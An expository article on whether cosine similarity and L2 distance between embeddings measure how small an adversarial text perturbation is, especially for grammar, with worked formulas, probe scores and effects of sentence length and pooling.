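# Cosine similarity and L2 distance as measures of how small an adversarial text perturbation is

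## Perturbed sentences, embeddings and syntactic judgements

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is intended to be small but alters a model's output. In text, the change may be one replaced word or one mistyped letter. To judge how small it is, researchers usually convert the original and altered sentences into embeddings and compare those. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents a word or a sentence. Two common measures are L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For example, *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) models an adversary who rewrites spam emails but must keep each message's cosine similarity to the original above some value, such as 0.9.

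Cosine similarity and L2 distance each combine everything the embeddings hold, including topic, tone, word choice and grammar, into a single number. It is unclear how much that number reflects grammar in particular.

### Smallness in images and in text

The study of adversarial perturbations began with images, where a small change is easy to define. A digital image is a grid of numbers, and a change is small if no number moves by more than a set amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tied that amount to the precision of image files. Many files use 8 bits per pixel and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier that responds to a finer change is therefore responding to detail the file cannot store. Shifting each pixel value by only 0.007 changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph.

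Goodfellow and his co-authors gave an arithmetical explanation. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the most damaging direction changes the model's sum by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε.

Fixed limits of this kind are still standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers, all from rankings that cap how much an attacker can change an image. The cap is 8/255 per pixel value on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 on ImageNet's photographs, and, in a second CIFAR-10 ranking, an L2 distance of 0.5 over the whole image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that perturbed and original pictures can look identical to the human eye.

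The smallest possible edit to a text changes a whole character or word, which a reader can see, whereas a pixel's intensity can change by as little as 1/255 of its range. Even such a small edit to a text can change a model's output. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that begins "Skip the film". Changing "film" to "films" switched the verdict of BERT, a widely used language model, from negative to positive. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing "runner" with "racer" changed its output from "entailment", at 86% confidence, to "contradiction", at 43%.

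Counting edits is the obvious substitute for a pixel limit, and it is a poor one. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "winter's" for "summer's" changes the meaning, and writing "compares" for "compare" breaks the grammar, yet each is a one-word edit. Counts also disagree with embedding scores. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports both for a set of 3,500 sentence pairs, with cosine similarities from a small sentence encoder:

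| Type of edit | Average characters changed | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 1.03 | 0.775 |
| Punctuation | 1.09 | 0.983 |
| Synonym | 5.89 | 0.828 |

By characters, typos are the smallest change of the three. By cosine similarity they are the largest.

Embeddings give text something like an image's pixel grid, because any two vectors of the same dimension have a distance between them. This is a large part of their appeal, but some researchers object to carrying ideas over from images. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue that much of the field adopted the definition of robustness used for images as its de facto standard, and that this definition covers only a narrow range of phenomena in language.

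### From a sentence to a vector

The two measures compare pairs of sentences such as "Can't anyone help you?" and its variant "Can't anyone service you?" *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023) used this pair to test how well language models preserve grammatical structure when words change. The variant is odd English, but "service" does the same grammatical job as "help", and an automatic parser assigned both sentences the same structure. The change is a syntax-preserving substitution, a word replacement meant to leave the sentence's structure and word classes unchanged.

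The first step is to split the text into words. Grammatically annotated collections of sentences usually divide "Can't" into "Ca" and "n't". Without the question mark, this gives five words: "Ca", "n't", "anyone", "help" and "you". Each word then receives a vector. In the models that Alzantot and colleagues attacked, that vector has 300 numbers and comes from GloVe, a fixed table with one entry per word.

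Five word vectors must still be combined into one sentence vector. One way is to join them end to end, which gives 5 × 300 = 1,500 numbers. La Malfa and colleagues define a sentence's representation this way, as l·d numbers for l words with d numbers each. Another way is pooling, which combines the word vectors into a single vector the same size as each word vector. The most common form is averaging, which adds the five vectors and divides by five, leaving 300 numbers. Unlike joining, averaging discards word order. With GloVe vectors, "Can't you help anyone?" and "Can't anyone help you?" have the same average, although the subject and object are swapped. The L2 distance between the two averages is therefore zero and the cosine similarity is 1.

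GloVe and Word2Vec give context-free embeddings, so a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. When "service" replaces "help", only the fourth vector changes. The other 1,200 numbers in the joined representation stay the same, so the L2 distance between the two sentences equals the distance between the two words. The average of the five word vectors changes by a fifth of that distance.

Models such as BERT and RoBERTa produce contextual embeddings instead. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes a context-free embedding as a function from one word to one vector, and a contextual embedding as a function from the whole sequence of words to a whole sequence of vectors. Swapping "help" for "service" can therefore change the vectors for "anyone" and "you" as well. In BERT, the vectors for all five words may change. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the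 vectors for words before the replacement stay the same and those for later words may change. The squared L2 distance between the joined representations is the sum of the squared shifts of all the words, and the replaced word may account for only part of it.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) measures how far a disturbance travels through GPT-2 by comparing the model's internal vectors for clean and altered text at each layer. For each adversarial substitution, it also tests a random word in the same position, which helps separate the effect of the adversarial choice from the effect of changing the word at all.

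### The two measures

For two vectors u and v with n numbers each, the L2 distance is

d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)

and the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. L2 distance starts at 0 for identical vectors and has no upper limit. Cosine similarity runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction.

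For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the differences are −1 and 1, so the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling v to (8, 6) leaves the cosine similarity at 0.96, because the direction has not changed, but raises the L2 distance to √29, or about 5.39. One score determines the other only when the lengths of the vectors are fixed.

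Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, or 0.04 in this example. Papers use the term inconsistently. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for cosine similarity under the heading "Cosine Distance", so it is worth checking whether a published figure is a similarity or a distance before comparing it with another.

Research on text perturbations uses both measures. Alzantot and colleagues used L2 distance to find replacement words near the original in GloVe embedding space. *SALMAN* (2025) deletes, inserts and swaps parts of a text, then measures the shift by the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings before and after. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) lists edit distance, cosine similarity and an angle-based score from a sentence encoder as separate metrics.

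Even when only meaning matters, a short distance may not indicate a small change. Word embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives "fast" and "slow" as an example.

### Syntactic judgements

Grammar needs its own measure, and the usual one is the dependency tree, which represents a sentence's structure as links between words, starting from one root word. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the word "store" is next to "was", but four links separate them in the tree. "Chef" is six words away from "was" but linked to it directly, because the chef was out of food. The tree for "Can't anyone help you?" is much flatter because "help" is the root and every other word attaches directly to it.

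A syntactic judgement is a prediction about a sentence's grammar, made by a model or by a small classifier that uses the model's embeddings. La Malfa and colleagues use four tasks to obtain such judgements.

| Task | Correct answer for "Can't anyone help you?" | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree reconstruction | Links from "help" to "Ca", "n't", "anyone" and "you" | Share of correct links recovered (UUAS) |
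| Word class | Auxiliary, particle, pronoun, verb, pronoun | Share of words with the right class |
| Root identification | "help" | Share of sentences with the right root |
| Tree depth | One link from the root to the furthest word | Rank correlation with the true depths |

The correct answers for the variant are the same, except that "service" replaces "help". If the judgement changes between the two sentences, at least one answer is wrong.

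Acceptability, meaning whether a sentence is grammatical at all, is another kind of judgement, and it can be read from a language model's probabilities. The standard test uses verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned the structure should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Hewitt's post describes several studies in which language models give the correct form a higher probability. Replacing "compare" with "compares" in the Shakespeare line should change this judgement, because it changes the grammar.

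### Probes and UUAS

BERT does not output syntax trees, so reading one from its embeddings requires a probe, a small model trained on sentences with known answers to predict one property from another model's embeddings. Training the probe does not change the larger model. The best-known design, from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), learns a linear transformation of the word vectors under which words close together in the tree are also close in space. The predicted tree is then the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

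The undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is the share of links in the correct tree that the predicted tree also contains. It ignores each link's direction and grammatical label, and by convention it leaves out punctuation. "Can't anyone help you?" has five words, counting "Ca" and "n't" separately, so its tree has four links. Suppose a probe links each word to the next ("Ca" to "n't", "n't" to "anyone", "anyone" to "help", "help" to "you"). Only the last two links are in the correct tree, so the UUAS is 2/4, or 50%. If the probe attached "n't" to "help" instead of to "anyone", it would score 75%.

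Linking each word to the next is a useful baseline because it requires no grammatical knowledge. Hewitt and Manning found that this baseline scored 48.9% on newspaper sentences, while a probe on the larger version of BERT scored 82.5%. The same kind of probe scored only 26.8% on vectors that carried no information about context or word position, which is good evidence that the probe was not learning the grammar by itself.

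UUAS ignores the direction of links, so a probe can recover every link and still be wrong about which word is the root, which is one reason to test the root separately. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds scores for the type and direction of links. Because UUAS is an average, it also hides large differences between kinds of link. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each grammatical relation separately in five models. Probes did best on links with fairly fixed wording, such as those inside set phrases, and worst on links that join two clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

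A good probe score is evidence about the model and the probe together. According to Hewitt's post, a probe can show that a model encodes a property in a form that this probe can extract, but whether the model has "learned" the property is a larger question.

### The question

Does a high cosine similarity or a low L2 distance show that a perturbation is small in the sense that matters for grammar? A syntax-preserving substitution, such as "service" for "help", is small in this sense if it leaves the syntactic judgements unchanged.

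La Malfa and colleagues define a representation as syntactically robust if, whenever the distance between a sentence and its variant is below some small ε, the difference in performance on every probing task is also below a set tolerance. The distance may be L2 or a cosine measure, but neither formula guarantees that a model will meet this condition. La Malfa and colleagues think, however, that L2 and related distances in embedding space do not reflect how a perturbation has affected the linguistic features that the model extracts.

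## How cosine similarity and L2 distance are related

How much the choice between the two measures matters depends on the lengths of the vectors.

### Length and angle

Let x be the vector of the original sentence, y the vector of the altered one, and θ the angle between them. Multiplying out the squared L2 distance gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ

Subtracting 2‖x‖‖y‖ and adding it back turns the first two terms into a square:

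‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos θ)

The term (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² is the length part. It is zero when the two vectors are equally long, and it does not affect cosine similarity. The other term, the angle part, contains the cosine distance.

For the earlier pair (3, 4) and (8, 6), the length part is (5 − 10)² = 25 and the angle part is 2 × 5 × 10 × 0.04 = 4, which add up to the squared distance of 29. Most of the squared distance therefore comes from the difference in length, which cosine similarity does not measure.

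The angle's contribution to L2 distance also scales with the vectors' lengths. Two vectors of length 1 that are 10 degrees apart have an L2 distance of 0.17, while two vectors of length 10 at the same angle have an L2 distance of 1.7.

### Reading a cosine as a displacement

If both vectors have the same length r, the length part vanishes and

‖x − y‖ = r√(2(1 − cos θ))

This formula converts a cosine similarity into a displacement, expressed as a share of the vector's length.

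| Cosine similarity | Cosine distance | Angle | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8° | 14% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 11° | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 18° | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 26° | 45% |

At a cosine of 0.98, the vector has moved by a fifth of its length, because displacement is proportional to the square root of the cosine distance. For small angles, measured in radians, the displacement is roughly rθ and the cosine distance is roughly θ²/2, so the cosine hardly falls over the first few degrees. A displacement of 1% gives a cosine of 0.99995, and a cosine that rounds to 1.00 can correspond to any displacement up to 10%.

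Converted to L2 distance, the spam study's cosine limit of 0.9 lets an email's vector move by 45% of its length, even if that length stays the same. The punctuation edits in *Prototype Transformer* had an average cosine of 0.983, and a single edit with that score moves the vector by 18% of its length. Whether 18% is a lot depends on how far apart unrelated sentences are in the same model. In some models, anisotropy gives even unrelated sentences a cosine near 1.

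When the original vector x and the perturbed vector y differ in length, their cosine similarity still sets a minimum L2 distance between them. For an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, that minimum is ‖x‖ sin θ, so a cosine of 0.98 means the distance is at least 19.9% of x's length. The cosine sets no maximum distance, because y can be arbitrarily long. However, if the L2 distance is at most a fraction q of x's length, with q below 1, the cosine is at least √(1 − q²). For example, a distance of 10% of x's length guarantees a cosine of about 0.995 or more.

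### Vectors of length one

Many encoders scale their output vectors to length one. For such vectors, each measure determines the other, so a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other.

Suppose a test accepts a perturbation only if its cosine similarity is at least ε. For unit vectors the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ. If cos θ ≥ ε, then 2 − 2 cos θ ≤ 2 − 2ε, and taking square roots gives

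‖x − y‖ ≤ √(2 − 2ε)

Every step also works in reverse, so a test with this maximum L2 distance accepts exactly the same perturbations.

Morris and colleagues prove the equivalence in an appendix because earlier work on word substitution had used both measures. They apply it to counter-fitted word vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. These vectors usually have length one, so the minimum cosine of 0.9 that they chose for word swaps, based on human ratings, corresponds to a maximum L2 distance of 0.45. They also note that Alzantot and colleagues tried both measures and saw no noticeable improvement from cosine, which could not have made a difference if the vectors had length one and the limits matched.

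L2 distance always falls as the cosine rises, but not at a constant rate, so the appendix mistakenly calls the two "directly proportional". Raising the cosine from 0.50 to 0.51 shortens the distance from 1.00 to 0.99, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 shortens the distance from 0.20 to 0.14. The square of the L2 distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so those two quantities are directly proportional.

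A monotone relation is enough for setting thresholds and ranking individual edits, but not for comparing averages. Suppose every vector has length one, and one attack makes two edits with L2 distances of 0 and 0.40 while another makes two edits of 0.25 each. The first attack has the smaller average L2 distance (0.20 against 0.25) but the larger average cosine distance (0.040 against 0.031). If a paper reports only averages, which attack appears to make smaller changes can therefore depend on the measure it uses.

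The two measures also add up differently over a chain of edits. Suppose an attacker replaces one word, then another, and each new version has a cosine of 0.98 with the one before it. If both edits turn the vector the same way, the total angle is 23 degrees and the cosine with the original sentence is 0.92. The second edit therefore quadruples the cosine distance, from 0.02 to 0.08. L2 distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two steps of 0.20 move the vector at most 0.40 from its starting point. A limit on each step's cosine thus allows more total change than it seems to, and comparing every version with the original sentence avoids this problem.

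### Where the two measures disagree

When vectors can differ in length, a perturbation can be large by L2 distance but zero by cosine similarity. If y = 1.5x, the direction is unchanged, so the cosine similarity is 1, but the L2 distance is half the length of x.

The two measures can also rank pairs in opposite orders:

| Pair of vectors | Cosine similarity | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.14 |
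| (10, 0) and (10, 1) | 0.995 | 1.00 |

The short vectors are closer by L2 distance, but the long vectors are more similar by cosine similarity, because they point in nearly the same direction while the short vectors are perpendicular. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the multiplier 2‖x‖‖y‖, which is 0.02 for the short pair and about 201 for the long pair. The length part of the formula contributes little, since it is zero for the short pair and 0.0025 for the long pair.

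A fixed L2 limit therefore allows larger changes in direction for short vectors than for long ones. With a limit of 1, a vector of length 10 can turn by less than 6 degrees, while a vector of length 2 can turn by up to 30 degrees.

Conflicts between cosine similarity and L2 distance seem to matter little for ordinary sentence pairs. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs, scoring each measure by the rank correlation between its values and the labels. L2 distance scored 0.0002 below cosine on the ten encoders whose vectors were well spread out, and 0.006 below it on the nine anisotropic ones. Scaling every vector to length one also barely changed the best alternative measure's gain over cosine.

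That is good evidence that the choice between cosine and L2 rarely matters when comparing naturally occurring sentences. It is weaker evidence about adversarial perturbations, because nobody selected those sentence pairs to exploit differences between the measures. An attacker limited only by cosine similarity can change a vector's length freely, though whether this helps depends on what the length encodes.

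### When length carries information

The case for ignoring length comes from older vectors that counted words. Duplicating a document's text doubles every count, which makes the vector twice as long without changing its direction. The topic is the same, so a measure of topic should not change. The survey *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) summarises the reasoning behind cosine as "the length of the vectors is irrelevant". It also cites a 2007 comparison by Bullinaria and Levy, in which cosine did better than five distance measures on four word-similarity tasks.

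Learned embeddings are not counts, and their lengths can reflect more than the amount of text. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied the vectors that the skip-gram version of Word2Vec learned from a 17-million-word corpus. For each word w, they calculated how much its presence changes the probabilities of the words around it:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log( p(w′|w) / p(w′) )

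Here p(w′) is how common the word w′ is overall, p(w′|w) is how common it is near w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The value is 0.04 for "the", since almost any word can appear near it, and 10.27 for the specialised term "dasyprocta", a genus of rodents. Vector length in these embeddings largely tracks how informative a word is. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a linear fit between this value and squared vector length accounted for 83% of the variation.

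Function words such as "the", "in" and "to" are among the least informative by this measure, so their vectors tend to be short. Replacing one word with another moves a joined sentence representation by at most the sum of the lengths of the two words' vectors. Replacing one function word with another therefore tends to produce only a small L2 distance, however much it changes the structure of the sentence.

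Oyama and colleagues extend the theory to contextual embeddings after centring the vectors and applying a linear transformation. In *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, however, Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) averaged each word's raw BERT vectors over its contexts and found that more frequent words had longer average vectors. The correlation between length and the logarithm of frequency was 0.38 for most words and 0.17 for very common words such as determiners and conjunctions. So a long vector may indicate an informative word in one model and a frequent word in another.

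A vector's length can carry information even if the model was trained only on angles. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied image models trained by comparing vectors with cosine similarity. A training step that improves a cosine moves the vector at right angles to itself, which, by Pythagoras's theorem, always makes it longer. Familiar kinds of input receive more of these steps, so their vectors grow longer. Models trained on CIFAR-10 images gave slightly shorter vectors to new CIFAR-10 images than to the training images, and much shorter ones to images from CIFAR-100. If text encoders behave similarly, an oddly worded variant of a sentence could have a noticeably shorter vector than the original, and cosine similarity would not reflect this difference.

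Whether to keep an embedding's length depends on the task. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, distinguish tasks in which the two inputs are interchangeable from tasks in which they play different roles. In document search, where the query and document play different roles, keeping the length of the document's embedding helped considerably. On one set of difficult searches, a retriever called Contriever scored 12.7 when only the query was normalised and 7.4 with cosine, which normalises both. Cosine did better on sentence similarity, where the inputs are interchangeable.

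Measuring a perturbation is a symmetric comparison because the distance between the original and the variant is the same in both directions. Cosine is therefore the natural default by Feng and Watanabe's criterion. However, their evidence for sentence pairs concerns similarity of meaning, and a measure can ignore vector length without harming judgements of meaning but still lose information about grammar.

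### Can a cosine be arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that some models leave both the lengths of learned vectors and the angles between them undetermined, as *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows.

Their example is a recommender system. X is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ is close to X. Each row of B is an item's vector, each row of XA is a user's vector, and the inner product of the two is the predicted score. One common training objective is to minimise

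‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values. Both terms depend only on the product ABᵀ. Multiplying a column of B by 3 and dividing the same column of A by 3 leaves the product unchanged, so training has no reason to prefer one version over the other.

A small case with one user and two items shows what this does to the two measures:

| Rescaling of the item vectors | Item vectors | User vector | Predicted scores | Cosine between items | L2 distance between items |
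|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| First number tripled | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Second number tripled | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 | 6 |

The predictions are identical in all three rows, but the items look unrelated, similar or nearly opposite depending on the row. Switching to L2 distance doesn't solve the problem, because it changes too. Steck and colleagues worked out an extreme case in which a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model produced very different patterns of similarity among the items.

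Whether the cosines are unique depends on the training objective. If the penalty is λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, the vectors can't be rescaled arbitrarily without changing the penalty. The solution is then unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that a unique cosine need not be a good measure of similarity. They suggest training on cosine similarity directly, or comparing the rows of XABᵀ, which do not depend on the scaling. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

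Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, not the measure. Requiring every item vector to have length one during training rules out most rescalings, because they would break that requirement. Normalising after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the directions. For example, scaling the item vectors in the table above to length one would leave the three cosines at 0, 0.8 and −0.8. Bouhsine accepts the warning for recommender systems trained on inner products, and for any model normalised only after training.

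The reply's main point is right, but its proof wrongly assumes that a rescaling which preserves every item's length must leave each dimension the items use unchanged. Stretching one dimension can compensate for shrinking another. For example, the unit vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first number of each by 1.4 and the second by 0.2 keeps both lengths at one, since (1.96 + 0.04)/2 = 1, but raises their cosine to 0.96. Dividing the numbers in the user's vector by the same factors keeps the predictions the same. With many varied items, no such rescaling can preserve all their lengths at once.

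Cosine similarity is easier to justify for a sentence encoder that was trained on it. The training compares sentences with each other, so the cosine between two sentences is the model's prediction, and no rescaling can change the cosine without changing the prediction. This guarantee doesn't extend to BERT's internal word vectors, because BERT was trained to predict missing words rather than to place similar sentences at small angles.

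Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows that the cosine similarity between a neural network's internal vectors can change while its output stays the same. If a layer produces the vector h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix D. When Cain did this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of internal vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a small image classifier the average change was 0.05, and with a stronger transformation 37% of the vectors had a different nearest neighbour. These networks are far simpler than language models, whose extra connections and normalisation layers may restrict which transformations leave the output unchanged.

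The same algebra applies to Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which learns a transformation P. Replacing every vector h with Dh and P with PD⁻¹ leaves the probe's distances, and so its trees, unchanged. Two sets of embeddings can therefore support identical syntactic judgements for every sentence but give the same perturbation different cosine and L2 scores. Both scores depend on the coordinates in which the model stores grammatical information as well as on the information itself.

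### Frequent words in BERT

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) reported an early measured case of cosine similarity misjudging words in context. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had marked whether the word had the same meaning in both, as "avoid" does in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball". Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine between the word's two BERT vectors passed a threshold of about 0.8, tuned on the training pairs.

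For the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts marked 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% passed the cosine test. Among pairs with the same meaning, each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.01. The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether its form was identical in both sentences. A second dataset showed the same tendency for pairs of different words.

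It is less clear why frequent words have lower cosines. Zhou and colleagues found that a frequent word's vectors spread over a larger region as its context varies, and they suspect that this lowers the cosines, but their formal argument covers only two dimensions. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues attribute the lower cosines to the greater length of frequent words' vectors, since the cosine formula divides by length. Length alone cannot explain the effect, because stretching a vector increases its inner products in the same proportion and leaves the cosine unchanged. Their account works only if inner products stay fairly stable as vectors grow longer, which they assume without testing.

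The correction, which multiplies the cosine by a factor that rises with word frequency, helps somewhat. On pairs not used to fit it, the test found 84% of the same-meaning pairs, up from 75%, but 61% of its "same meaning" answers were right, down from 64%.

Both studies used English text and BERT-base, so the size of the effect may differ in newer encoders. Where the effect holds, a fixed cosine threshold is stricter on common words than on rare ones. Replacing a common verb such as "help" could fail the test when an equally harmless replacement of a rarer verb would pass.

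## What else moves the score: sentence length, pooling and the shape of the embedding space

An edit's score depends on more than the size of the edit. Replacing the same word lowers the cosine similarity less in a long sentence than in a short one, and in some models almost any two sentences have a cosine similarity close to 1.

### Sentence length

Take a sentence of l words whose context-free vectors all have length r, and join them end to end, as La Malfa and colleagues do. An attacker replaces τ of the words, and the average cosine between an old word and its replacement is c. Each unchanged word adds r² to the inner product of the two sentence vectors, and each replaced word adds cr² on average. Both sentence vectors have length r√l, so dividing the inner product by lr² gives

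cosine similarity = 1 − (τ/l)(1 − c)

In the L2 distance the unchanged words cancel. Each replaced word adds 2r²(1 − c) to the squared distance on average, which gives

L2 distance = r√(2τ(1 − c))

Sentence length appears in the first formula but not in the second. The table shows what happens when an attacker replaces two words with unrelated ones (c = 0):

| Words in sentence | Cosine similarity | L2 distance |
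|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2r |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2r |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2r |
| 40 | 0.95 | 2r |

A limit on cosine therefore restricts the share of words an attacker can change, while a limit on L2 distance restricts the number. With a minimum cosine of 0.9, the attacker can replace one word in ten with an unrelated one. In a 40-word sentence, those four words could include the subject and the main verb. A maximum L2 distance of 2r lets the attacker replace two words with unrelated ones in any sentence, even one with only two words.

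Neither formula has a term for a word's place in the dependency tree, so replacing the root of the sentence changes either score as much as replacing an adjective does, if c is the same.

If the word vectors differ in length, longer ones count for more. When each replacement vector is as long as the original, the cosine falls by the sum of rᵢ²(1 − cᵢ) over the replaced words, divided by the sum of rᵢ² over all the words, where rᵢ is the length of a word's vector and cᵢ is the cosine between that vector and its replacement. A vector half as long as the others therefore has a quarter of their weight. Swapping such a word for an unrelated one in a 20-word sentence gives a cosine of 0.987, compared with 0.95 for a word with a full-length vector. Function words tend to have short vectors in Word2Vec, so both cosine and L2 distance can understate an edit that replaces "because" with "of".

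With contextual embeddings, replacing a word also changes the vectors of the unchanged words. If all the vectors still have length r, the cosine between the joined representations is the average of the cosines for the individual words. Suppose two replaced words have cosines of 0.5 with the originals, and every other word has a cosine of 0.98 with its original vector. In a 20-word sentence, the overall cosine is 0.93 and the L2 distance is 1.65r. In a 40-word sentence, the cosine is 0.96 and the distance is 1.88r. The edit is therefore smaller in the longer sentence by cosine but larger by L2 distance. Sentence length could affect the distances that La Malfa and colleagues measured in BERT and RoBERTa.

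### Averaging the word vectors

Averaging divides the sum of the word vectors by l, so it also divides the shift by l. If any two different words in the sentence have the same cosine a, the L2 distance between the averages is

L2 distance = r√(2τ(1 − c)) / l

When a sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, each of length r, replacing two words with unrelated ones (cosine c = 0) moves it by 0.10r in a 20-word sentence and by 0.05r in a 40-word one. An L2 limit that suits short sentences is therefore too lenient for long ones. Joining the word vectors instead of averaging them avoids this problem.

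The cosine between the averages is

cosine similarity = 1 − (τ/l)(1 − c) / (1 + (l − 1)a)

When a = 0, this is the same as for joined vectors. But real word vectors usually have something in common, which averaging preserves while their differences partly cancel. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports an average cosine between random words of 0.104 in GloVe and 0.130 in Word2Vec. With the GloVe value for both a and c, replacing two words in a 20-word sentence gives a cosine of 0.970 for averaged vectors and 0.910 for joined vectors. In a 40-word sentence, the values are 0.991 and 0.955. Doubling the length therefore cuts the cosine distance by about 70% for averaged vectors and by half for joined vectors.

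Averaging also makes unrelated sentences look alike. Under the same assumptions, two sentences of l words with nothing in common have a cosine of

la / (1 + (l − 1)a)

With GloVe's value of a, that is 0.70 for 20-word sentences and 0.82 for 40-word ones.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found a similar effect in contextual models. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut them to the same length, and calculated the average cosine between different comments. They used three encoders, DeBERTa (a relative of BERT) with its word vectors averaged, and BGE and mpnet, which were trained to compare sentences.

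| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |

The mpnet cosines stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend. BGE was trained on sentence similarity and shows the larger increase, so such training does not guarantee protection from length effects.

The pattern also appears in comments at their original length. In DeBERTa, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.879 if both comments have fewer than 15 words and 0.970 if both have more than 120. A cosine of 0.95 is therefore well above average for two short comments but below average for two long ones.

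This effect was large enough to produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu reported that comments by conservatives in one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, compared with the previous trend, while comments by liberals in a sister forum changed much less. Liu and Shu swapped every comment for a random one of similar length from any group and any month. This removed everything but length, and the difference between the two groups was still 81% of its original size, because the conservatives' comments had been getting shorter and then stopped shrinking.

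The direction of the length bias can vary between encoders. On answers from the question site Stack Exchange, DeBERTa's cosines rose with length, BGE's were nearly flat, and mpnet's fell as length increased to about 40 words. The averaging formula describes context-free vectors, so the effect of length on a contextual encoder has to be measured.

The variety of meaning within a text may matter more than its length, as *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues. For sentence vectors of length one, the average cosine between the sentences and their pooled vector equals the length of their mean. For ten sentences, this is 0.91 if their average pairwise cosine is 0.8, and 0.53 if it is 0.2. The same tendency appeared in real encoders that processed ten sentences as one text. The vector of a varied text is thus a poor summary of any one of its sentences, and editing one sentence may barely change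 the vector.

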